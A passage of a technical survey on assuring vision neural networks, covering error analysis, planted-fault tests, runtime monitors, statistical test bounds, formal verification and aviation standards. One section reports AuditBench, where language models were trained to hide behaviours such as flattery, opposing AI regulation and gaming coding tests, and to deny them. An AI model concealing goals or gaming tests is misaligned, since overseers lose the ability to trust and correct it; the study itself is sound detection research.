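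Another approach starts from the network's mistakes, as Fahmy and colleagues did when they grouped errors by heatmap. Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) took this approach earlier in *Fibres of Failure*, using a network that read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They flipped a quarter of the pixels at random, which reduced its accuracy to about 41%. They then grouped the pictures by 9,472 internal activations and the probability the network assigned to the right digit. This produced about 40 groups made up largely of errors, including several in which the network tended to read a 5 as an 8.

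Carlsson and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise these groups. When a picture matched a group, they replaced the network's answer with that group's true digit. This raised accuracy from 41.14% to 60.47% on new pictures with the same kind of noise. The correction didn't require naming the cause of any group, but they didn't test it on a different kind of noise.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, analyse a network's errors in terms of concepts. They divide the activations just before the head into about ten unnamed concepts per class. For each mistake, they calculate which small change to the activations would move the network towards the right answer. For example, if the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, this change tends to remove the concept "sea". If it mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the change tends to add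 "sea". The bird's features change much less, since they already match the true label.

A concept's bias score is the average of how often the correction adds the concept to missed members of the class and how often it removes the concept from pictures wrongly assigned to the class. If the correction adds "sea" to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the pictures wrongly classified as waterbirds, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any score above 0.55 as suspicious.

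On Waterbirds, the concepts above this threshold were mostly background, and suppressing the highest-ranked ones raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points without retraining. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, the gain was up to 10.4 points. But the suspicious concepts there matched gender only weakly, so the method found concepts that influenced the decision without clearly identifying the known bias.

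Suppression worked better here than pruning did in the skin-cancer model. One likely reason is that these networks started from pretrained weights, so they had good core features they could still rely on, as in the experiments with retrained heads. Like grouping errors by heatmap, the method can only be used when there are mistakes to analyze.

### Tests with planted faults

SemanticLens found real problems in the "ox" and skin-cancer models, but nobody knows how many it missed, because there is no complete list of what those networks had learned. To test whether a tool misses problems, researchers can plant a fault in a network and check whether the tool finds it.

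*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows how Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights the regions of a picture that influenced the answer, can miss a spurious feature. A ResNet-18 learned to tell sheep from cows using training pictures in which a red patch marked the sheep. It then often misclassified sheep without a patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause, because these pictures contained no patch to highlight. Tracing the error to the most influential training pictures did reveal it. A neuron audit might also have found the patch, but only if some of the audited pictures contained one.

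Combining heatmaps from many pictures can help reveal faults. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), the planted fault was a watermark on pictures of zebras, and the combined maps clearly revealed it once at least 15% of those pictures had it. The signal was weaker below that level, but this may be accurate, since the network relied less on the watermark when it was rarer.

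*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closer to a proper count. Its researchers planted five spurious sounds in different training sets, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The paper's tool clearly identified three of these four. For the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that hadn't learned a shortcut. This is a good result, but with only four learned shortcuts, one more miss would have lowered the success rate by 25 points.

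The largest of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), uses 56 language models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best additional tool used a helper model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the tested model's internal parts.

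Tools that read or changed internal activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with one model, which opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded on that model in 8 of 16 attempts with them and 1 of 16 without, but with two of the tools that lacked internal access, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

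The low scores were partly due to how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder detected features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such clues better, and the agent here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is now well behind the strongest models.

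It is also unclear how well results on planted faults carry over to faults that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary considerably with how researchers planted the behaviour. A tool that finds three of four planted sounds may do worse on a fault like the ink marks around skin lesions, which entered the data unintentionally.

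## Monitoring internal features in operation

Auditors can examine a network before it is used, but a vehicle also needs a monitor to check, during operation, whether the network's answer for each new image can be trusted. The simplest monitor rejects any answer whose confidence, the highest softmax probability, is below a threshold. It accepts every wrong answer with confidence above the threshold, so several researchers have built monitors that also use the network's internal features.

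### What confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out how little of the feature vector affects confidence at any one moment. Let k be the predicted class, p_j the probability of class j, and w_j the row of weights for class j in the head. If the features change by a small step δ, the confidence p_k changes by approximately

p_k (w_k − Σ p_j w_j) · δ,

where the sum runs over all classes. For a given picture, everything before the dot is one fixed list of numbers, which is a single direction in feature space. A step at right angles to it leaves the confidence unchanged to first order, meaning that any remaining effect shrinks with the square of the step. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so its confidence is locally blind to 767 of 768 independent directions. At 99% confidence, even the remaining direction has little effect, because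 w_k then makes up 99% of the average subtracted from it.

With only two classes, some changes to the features leave the output exactly the same, however large the changes are. The bad head in the bird example calculated b + 1.5g from the bird's shape b and the background g. A waterbird on water (b = 1, g = 1) scores 2.5. If the features could take other values, a picture with a very landbird-like shape (b = −2) and an even stronger water background (g = 3) would also score 2.5, and the head would classify it as a waterbird with the same 92% confidence. A monitor that reads b and g separately could detect the conflict between them.

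The head can preserve this information. ViT-B/16 has 1,000 classes and only 768 features, so its scores can together preserve the whole feature vector. The monitor loses the information by keeping only the highest probability. Calibration can't restore it, since temperature scaling only rescales the same scores.

However, any smooth score that reduces the features to one number has a single gradient at each point, so it is also locally insensitive to 767 directions. This includes the combined score that Shin and Kim propose. They describe the result as a necessary condition, meaning that a useful second signal has to vary in directions that leave confidence unchanged. Experiments have to show whether any of those directions help predict errors.

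### A second signal from the leftover features

On ViT-B/16, an existing detector that measures how far a picture's full feature vector lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data was no better than guessing at separating wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.49. Confidence alone reached 0.85. Shin and Kim also found that comparing a picture with its predicted class, instead of with all the training data, improved a feature-based detector by 5.6 percentage points when they used it alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. They suggest that the classification head already uses the features that separate the classes, so measuring them again adds little.

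Their own detector, CANARY, therefore removes the directions in which the features vary most and looks at what is left:

1. Collect the features of all training pictures that the network classifies correctly, and subtract their average μ.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 512 directions in which these features vary most. Remove them, which leaves the residual r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ), where the columns of V are the 512 directions. On ViT-B/16, the residual has 256 dimensions.
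3. For a new picture, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the training pictures of the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance into a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation pictures that have a larger distance. Convert the confidence into a percentile s_m in the same way, so that a high value again means a typical correct answer.
5. Combine them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and reject pictures with a low S. Developers choose the weight w on ordinary validation pictures.

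Suppose a picture has average confidence (s_m = 0.5), but its residual is further from the predicted class than those of 98% of correct pictures (s_r = 0.02). With w = 0.7, the unusual residual lowers S as much as a drop in confidence from the 50th percentile to the 13th would. With w = 0.95, it lowers S only as much as a drop to the 42nd percentile would.

Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, a set of difficult natural photos, and a set of drawings and other renditions. CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of the 385 cases on their main measure of ranking quality, and in 379 on AUROC. Its worst loss in AUROC was 0.0002. The averages show how much it gained:

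| Network | Confidence, ordinary pictures | Confidence, shifted pictures | CANARY, shifted pictures | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.70 |

All the figures except w are AUROC. Given 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer from ViT-B/16, confidence would order about 8,537 correctly and CANARY about 8,545, or eight more. For EfficientNet-B4, the improvement would be 88 pairs. The largest gains came from networks whose confidence predicted correctness poorly even on ordinary pictures. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training followed the same pattern, with the weaker one gaining 0.42 points and the stronger one 0.08.

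The count of 382 is less impressive than it sounds because, with w = 0.95, the combined score stays so close to confidence that it can hardly do much worse. Most of the conditions are also altered versions of the same photographs. Still, a developer can predict from ordinary pictures whether the monitor is worth adding, and running it takes only about 50 microseconds per picture.

CANARY also can't detect an unfamiliar picture whose features are typical of the wrong class, as Shin and Kim acknowledge, so it doesn't protect against feature collapse.

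### A landing system that checks for runway features

A concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives official guidance somewhat related to monitoring internal features. Under its objectives for developers, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits, and whether its confidence is high enough, and it should record the results. EASA acknowledges that the paper's assurance process may not make the inner design of complex models such as neural networks transparent enough.

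In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) add the network's internal features as a third monitoring target, besides inputs and outputs. They cite EASA's human-factors objectives, which concern a system's "situation representation", and take that term to mean the features inside the network. The monitoring objectives for inputs, outputs and confidence don't mention such features, so this reading goes beyond those objectives. None of the guidance is binding yet. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 and was still preparing its response to public comments in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

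Valentin and colleagues studied a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera picture, from which other software can calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The network is a small vision transformer that divides the picture into 16 × 16 patches and represents each with 384 numbers. For each corner, the head scores every patch, turns the 256 scores into weights with a softmax, and uses them to average the patches' positions. The head has only about 1,500 parameters, so most of the processing has to happen earlier, when the network computes the features.

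They first used K-SVD, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder, to break the features down into 512 directions, with at most eight describing each patch. They then sorted the directions into "content", such as runway edges and markings, and "style", such as colour and haze, by comparing how often each direction was active in pictures from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery. A direction active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of the patches from the four sources has a standard deviation of 0.07 times its mean. One with rates of 36%, 2%, 1% and 1% has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5 times the mean. The half of the directions with the lowest ratios of standard deviation to mean count as content, and the other half as style.

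Valentin and colleagues measured how much the head relies on each direction by multiplying the size of the head's response to it by the direction's average strength. Content directions accounted for 82% of the total. They present this as evidence that the network finds runways by their real structure.

Their own control weakens that conclusion. They trained the same network from random weights, without the usual pretraining, and for twice as long. Its median error on test pictures was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, and its mean error was 7.4 instead of 4.4. Yet its content share was 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the earlier 82%. The content score did not reflect whatever made this network clearly worse, and they acknowledge that it can't explain the difference.

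The definition of content may be part of the problem, because it is based on stability instead of relevance. If trees stood behind the stop signs in all four sources of a road-sign dataset, "trees" would count as content. Valentin and colleagues give a similar example, clear skies. The reliance score can also include influence that cancels out. A direction that is equally strong in all 256 patches adds the same amount to every patch's score, so it doesn't change the softmax weights.

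The monitor itself combines the patches, using the head's own weights, into one summary of the picture. It checks which directions are active in the summary and calculates

p = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a_j is 1 if direction j is active and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the network has what it needs. Valentin and colleagues required b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore distrusts the picture by default, and each active direction can only increase its trust. With b = −3 and two directions weighted 2 and 2.5, for example, p is 5% if neither is active, 27% if only the first is, and 82% if both are. An engineer can read off which expected features were missing, which is harder with a general measure of unusualness.

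A penalty on the weights reduced the number of directions in use to 34, of which 78% were content. With these, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 at rejecting crops that contained none of the runway's four corners. The test therefore shows that the features can be used to detect whether a runway is there, which is much easier than judging whether the network has located it accurately. The landing system also assumes that an earlier stage finds the runway and crops the picture around it, so such crops should reach the network only when that stage fails.

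Pictures that contain a runway but produce large errors are more worrying. Valentin and colleagues attribute the high mean error to these pictures, many of which show the runway partly hidden or out of frame. They don't report whether the monitor would reject them, or compare it with a simpler check, such as whether the head's weights are concentrated on a few patches or spread over the whole picture. The monitor can detect when the extractor has not produced the usual runway features, but if those features are all present and the head still puts a corner in the wrong place, the monitor's formula would not lower p.

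### A probe under new conditions

The runway monitor learned from the same kind of bad picture it later had to detect. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested what happens when the disturbance changes. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera pictures and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. On five simulated tasks, it succeeded in 57 of 100 undisturbed episodes. When a black rectangle covered part of the picture, it succeeded in 17.

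Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe to recognise, from the activations in one layer, the steps shortly before a failure. They trained it only on episodes with the black rectangle, and then also tested it on pictures that jumped from side to side as if the camera were shaking. These were the results for steps from failed episodes:

| Disturbance | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | 0.972 | 0.352 |
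| Camera jitter | 0.689 | 0.062 |

Average precision is roughly the share of warnings that are correct, averaged over possible thresholds. It is low even for the rectangle because only a few steps in each episode come shortly before the failure. A third disturbance, which changed the colours, caused no failures, so it could not test the probe.

The probe would probably score below 0.972 on new episodes. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so part of the score may come from situations repeated from training. The probe may also have detected how far an episode had progressed, because the researchers used the end of the episode as the failure time when no earlier sign of failure appeared. The camera-jitter test used the same starting positions, so its score of 0.689 does not come from independent episodes either.

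The probe detected the black rectangle, which a simple check of the outputs missed. That check measured how much the robot's actions changed when the picture changed slightly, and its AUROC for the rectangle was 0.496, no better than chance. Mahato and Ren did not compare the probe with a monitor that sees only the camera pictures, which might detect a black rectangle just as well.

### Frequencies inside the network

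Another kind of monitor treats activations as signals and analyzes their frequencies. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, recorded activations at five points in a ResNet-50 that classified CIFAR-10 images. A small additional network received summaries of the activations' frequencies, their patterns at different scales, and statistics such as their variance, and learned to predict whether the classification was wrong.

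The idea is that errors make the frequency content change more abruptly from one recorded point to the next. Arunan measured this "spectral drift" and found an average of 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones. This 1.9% difference is statistically significant but far smaller than the variation among individual pictures (standard deviation about 1). If the values follow bell curves, a randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher drift than a randomly chosen right one only about 54% of the time.

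The complete monitor averaged an AUROC of 79.0% over three training runs, which scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. The second run did no better than chance. When Arunan removed the frequency part from the first run's design, the score rose from 90.9% to 95.8%, so there is little evidence that the monitor works because of frequencies. On the shallower ResNet-18, the complete monitor scored only 51.9%.

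The comparison with confidence is also doubtful. Arunan reports an AUROC of 50.5% for confidence, no better than guessing. Shin and Kim measured 79% for two other networks on corrupted pictures from CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and about 88% on that dataset's uncorrupted pictures. The networks and data differ, but a chance-level result for such a well-established method suggests a problem in the test. CANARY improves less, but over a much more credible baseline. It is also faster than the spectral monitor, which takes 15 milliseconds per picture, nearly half of the 33 available at 30 pictures a second.

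### False alarms at video speed

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of the good pictures raises 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. To average about one false alarm an hour, it can reject only 0.001% of the good pictures.

AUROC doesn't show how many failures a monitor would still catch at such a threshold, because it averages over all thresholds. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that the scores for good and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width. These are the shares of bad cases that each monitor would then catch:

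| Monitor | AUROC | 5% false alarms (5,400 an hour) | 1% (1,080 an hour) | 0.001% (about 1 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY on ViT-B/16 | 0.8545 | 44% | 20% | 0.3% |
| Runway monitor | 0.96 | 80% | 56% | 4% |
| OpenVLA probe, black rectangle | 0.972 | 85% | 65% | 6% |
| OpenVLA probe, camera jitter | 0.689 | 17% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

The values in the last column depend heavily on the assumed curves because they come from the curves' extreme ends. But the table shows why an AUROC of 0.96 can be excellent for sorting a collection of pictures and still be inadequate for deciding when to stop a vehicle.

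Failures are also rare in a system that is good enough to use. Suppose the landing network misreads one picture in 10,000, or about 11 an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the runway monitor would catch about nine of these each hour but also reject 5,400 pictures the network had read correctly, so fewer than one rejection in 600 would be justified.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce a 5% false alarm rate to 0.25%. But successive video frames are nearly identical, so a monitor that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next. Mahato and Ren set their threshold so that 5% of the steps in undisturbed episodes exceeded it, and required two such steps in a row for a warning. Their figures imply that an episode lasted roughly 380 steps,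 so independent errors would have caused about one warning per episode. The best version of their probe produced 3.32 per episode, though some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails even without a disturbance.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. At 30 pictures per second, a two-minute landing approach contains 3,600 pictures, so a false alarm rate of 1% means 36 false alarms. If these are scattered, they do little harm as long as the aircraft ignores each rejected picture and uses the previous position until the next one arrives. The system would be useless, however, if every rejection made the pilot abandon the landing. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe shows the danger of handling false alarms by delaying the response to every alarm.

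A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly rejects fewer than 0.001% of good pictures, a team would need to test it on about 300,000 independent good pictures and get no false alarms. The runway study's test set has 47,472 pictures. A camera records 300,000 frames in less than three hours, but frames from the same approach are far from independent, so the team would need recordings from many different approaches, runways and weather conditions.

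## Safety evidence from inputs and outputs alone

Engineers can also argue that a network is safe enough without knowing what its parts do. They can test it on many inputs, check every possible input, prove that its outputs stay within limits, or design the rest of the system so that a wrong answer does little harm. None of these methods depends on whether a mistake began in the feature extractor or the head. For some systems, these methods give stronger assurance than any analysis of features could.

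### How much a clean test record proves

The figure of 300,000 pictures for a monitor's false alarms comes from a general rule. If a classifier misreads a share p of all stop signs, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n stop signs chosen independently and at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, that chance is 37% for 1,000 signs and 5% for 3,000. After 3,000 correct answers in a row, a team can therefore rule out error rates above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

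In general, the bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

If a vehicle can tolerate one misread sign in 10,000, then 30,000 correct answers are enough evidence, whatever features the network uses. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites aviation's strictest target, a limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying non-stop would need 342 years, and the count would start again whenever the developers retrained the network.

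The rule also holds only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a classifier misreads every stop sign on a treeless street, and one in 1,000 stop signs in the test region stands on such a street. The classifier has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests there, and if it passes, the team would put its error rate below 0.3%. In a city where 20% of stop signs stand on treeless streets, its error rate is at least 20%. A larger test in the first region would probably have revealed this problem, but no amount of testing there can reveal failures that occur only in conditions the region lacks.

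Learning theory offers a bound based on the training data instead. EASA asks developers how much worse a model could do in use than in development, and gives a classical formula for the largest gap:

√((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ))/N)

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. With a million examples, d = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the bound allows a gap of up to 55 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large, separate test set instead, which again means counting mistakes.

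### A certificate for a black box

Levy and Perl want to turn statistical testing into a certificate that regulators could require. A public authority would first decide how often a system may fail and which disturbances it must withstand. The developer would then have to show that the failure rate stays below that limit, using two existing tools that don't need access to the network's weights. The first tool, RoMA, examines one picture at a time:

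1. Make many slightly altered copies of the picture. For each copy, record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class.
2. Test whether these values follow a bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard transformation and test again.
3. Calculate from the curve how often a wrong class would exceed a chosen confidence threshold.

The second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over a random sample of pictures from one class and adds a margin for sampling error.

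Under this procedure, someone must publicly state an acceptable failure rate before the test, and others can repeat the test to check the result. For small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

That accuracy is not enough to support a target of one in a billion. gRoMA calculates its margin using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the average of n values between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by t or more to at most e^(−2nt²). For a margin of one billionth with 99% confidence, n must be ln(100)/(2t²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate n in advance, but Levy and Perl don't give this figure. Processing that many pictures at a million a second would take about 73,000 years.

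The bell curve is also a problem, because a one-in-a-billion value lies six standard deviations above its centre. A sample of 1,000 altered pictures will rarely contain a value even four standard deviations above, so it can't show whether the curve still fits at six.

The certificate's "failure rate" also leaves out some failures. gRoMA starts from pictures that the network classifies correctly and measures how often a disturbance would make the network misclassify them. If the network already misreads every stop sign on a treeless street, those pictures aren't counted. Levy and Perl exclude unfamiliar inputs from the guarantee and warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They outline their main example, an emergency braking system exposed to glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, but give no measurements for it.

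A neuron audit may help a team find a narrow weakness by suggesting which pictures to test, as the palm-tree neurons in the "ox" audit did. The tests themselves need only inputs and outputs.

### Checking every input

A team that can check every input doesn't need to estimate an error rate. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid a collision. ACAS X takes its advice from a table that, even in a much reduced form, needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while the flight computer they use for comparison has 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong.

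The horizontal version has 40 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are closest. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading, and chooses one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left". The 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings make 53,792 possible inputs. Christensen and colleagues ran every network on all of its inputs and compared the answers with the original table. They stored each input that the network got wrong, with the right answer, in a lookup table. In flight, the computer searches this lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The network and lookup table together are called a safety net.

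| Version | Networks | Inputs per network | Network correct | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the original table on all of these inputs. This would be true even with a very bad network, which would need a larger lookup table. Internal analysis might save memory here, but it could not make the answers on these inputs more correct.

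The guarantee applies only to inputs on the grid. For inputs between grid points, the computer rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that the table gives good advice.

This method is hard to use elsewhere mainly because it needs a correct answer for every input. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full version of ACAS X for drones would have about 1.2 billion possible inputs per network, which could still be checked one by one. The four-sign classifier takes 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values in an ordinary digital picture, so there are about 10^29,592 possible pictures, and nobody has a table of their correct labels. Exhaustive checking can therefore replace internal analysis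 for a small controller with a few numerical inputs, but not for a network that takes camera images.

### Proofs about sets of inputs

Formal verification proves that a network has a property for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tested. For example, the toy stop-sign classifier computes the score s = w₁ · octagon + w₂ · trees − 3, and a positive score means "stop sign". Suppose it must recognise a stop sign whenever "octagon" is between 0.8 and 1, whatever the value of "trees" between 0 and 1. With weights of 6 and 0, the lowest possible score is 6 × 0.8 − 3 = 1.8, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. With weights of 3 and 3, the lowest score is 3 × 0.8 − 3 = −0.6, so the property is false, and an octagon value of 0.8 with no trees is a counterexample.

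Deep networks are harder to verify because each ReLU unit can be on or off, so every unit whose state hasn't been determined can double the number of cases to check. Reluplex, the first solver of its kind for deep networks, proved ten properties of early networks for the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network had about 300 neurons, which allows up to about 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states.

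Faster methods calculate a range for each unit's output and pass these ranges to the next layer, but this can lose information about how the units' outputs are related. For example, if two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a calculation that uses only their separate ranges puts the difference between −1 and 1. Such a method may therefore fail to prove a property that is true.

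Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that used such proofs to cover the gaps between grid points. Its developers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove, for each box, that the network's advice was consistent with the table. Where they couldn't, they stored the table's entries for that box. They did this for only one fixed speed for each aircraft and one value of the time until the aircraft are closest.

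The networks in the 2026 safety nets are also small, with 300 or 500 hidden units each. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks, which forces developers to rely on testing. Levy and Perl base their limit of a few thousand neurons on the work that introduced Reluplex, so it is not a good guide to newer solvers. The number of neurons is also only part of the difficulty, since a proof about tiny changes to one picture can be much easier than a proof about a wide range of inputs to the same network.

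Even an unlimited solver would need a property to prove. The National Academies ask how anyone would specify, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. Developers therefore usually choose an image with a known label and try to prove that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Many ordinary changes exceed that limit. Moving the camera by one pixel can turn every black pixel white and every white pixel black in a row of thin stripes. Similarly, a proof about a stop sign in front of trees does not cover one on a treeless street. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but, in its 2024 guidance, describes them as limited to local evaluations.

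Formal verification is a partial exception because the solver needs every weight in the network, though nobody has to know what a neuron represents. If a network has few inputs and engineers can write down what it must do, a proof that it meets that requirement means they don't need to audit its features for it. For networks that process camera images, the available proofs cover too little to replace an audit.

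### Systems that tolerate a wrong class

The network's error rate matters less if the rest of the system can tolerate its mistakes. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone could make errors rare enough for high-risk functions, and recommend designing the software to tolerate them. They suggest, for example, a safety envelope, in which engineers define a set of behaviours known to be safe and the network may choose only among these. If every available option really is safe in the current situation, a wrong choice may waste time but can't cause a crash.

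The National Academies give an example of a system that allows for uncertainty. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer, which may allow the vision system to recognise it. The car can do this even if the cause of the failure is unknown.

Redundancy can also make statistical testing practical. Suppose harm occurs only if two independent sensor systems fail in the same hour. The pair meets a target of one such event per billion hours if each system fails no more than about once in 32,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, a team could show this with about 95,000 failure-free hours for each system, instead of three billion for the pair.

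The whole saving depends on independence. Suppose two cameras with separate networks each miss 0.1% of obstacles. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But suppose half of each camera's misses happen in fog, and only 1% of obstacles appear in fog. Each camera then misses 5% of obstacles in fog. Even if the misses are otherwise independent, both cameras miss about one obstacle in 40,000.

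A shortcut that both networks have learned would have the same effect as the fog. Internal analysis could help detect it, since neuron audits can show that two networks rely on different features, as they did for ResNet and VGG-16 with palm trees. A team can also count how often both networks fail on the same test pictures, but it will need many pictures if shared failures are rare. A sensor that doesn't use pictures, such as the underwater vehicle's acoustic guidance, is a simpler way to avoid a shared visual shortcut.

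A fallback also has to start at the right time. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system that is allowed to operate only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. The car can get its position from satellites, but it may need computer vision to detect fog, and a fog detector that uses machine learning will also make mistakes. Unless an independent sensor can trigger the fallback, the team has to know whether the network's confidence or features reliably indicate that something is wrong. The reason for the network's mistake matters much less if there is such a sensor and the fallback is safe.

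### Repairing a network that fails its tests

Output tests are enough to show that a network isn't ready for use. They may also be enough for the team to repair it, because the team can add more training pictures of the kind the network got wrong, retrain it and test it again without knowing which layer was responsible.

But this kind of trial and error uses up test data. EASA warns that changing a model in response to its test results may invalidate the test set, in which case the team has to create a new, independent one. With a target of one error in 10,000, each attempt could require another 30,000 pictures. Finding the cause first can avoid some of these attempts. In the Dominoes experiment with cars and trucks, for example, further attempts to retrain a linear head would have been wasted.

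Accident investigators also need to know causes. EASA lists them, along with developers and certification authorities, among the people who may need a detailed explanation of how a model works. A low average failure rate would not explain why a particular aircraft went off course.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The version of ISO 26262 that Salay and colleagues examined in 2017 was not designed for machine learning. It requires developers to divide software into small, coherent components, and lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to individual components. Salay and colleagues treat a whole trained model as one such component. Many of the techniques are black-box tests that work for a model as well as for ordinary code. Fault injection can alter a network's internal parts, for example by breaking links or changing weights at random, but it tests how the network responds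 to damage, not whether it learned the right features. For functions in the highest risk class, the standard highly recommends both graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy.

Failures of feature extraction and classification fall within the scope of ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle standard for AI. Being in scope does not alone require a manufacturer to trace such a failure to a particular layer.

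EASA's 2024 guidance is more specific about neural networks. These are some of its objectives for developers:

| Objective | What the developer should provide | Analysis of internal parts |
|---|---|---|
| LM-01 | A description of the model's architecture | Description only |
| LM-10 | Verification of the model's behaviour against its requirements | Not required |
| LM-12 | Evidence that the model is stable when inputs vary slightly, for example through sensor noise | Not required |
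| LM-13 | Evidence that the model is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog | Not required |
| EXP-03 | Methods that explain the model, its individual outputs or both | Suggested as one option |
| SRM-02 | Extra protection if the other evidence leaves too much risk | Not required |

EXP-03 comes closest to requiring internal analysis. EASA's examples for convolutional networks include visualising filters and finding the inputs that most activate a part of the network. EASA describes these examples as illustrative, and developers may choose other methods that meet the need for explanation they have identified.

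SRM-02 allows developers who can't open the "black box" far enough to monitor the model's output instead and switch to a traditional backup system when necessary. But EASA says it will initially reject machine learning in components at the two highest levels of criticality. A vision network for a function limited to one failure per billion hours would therefore be unlikely to qualify at first, even with a good certificate from black-box tests.

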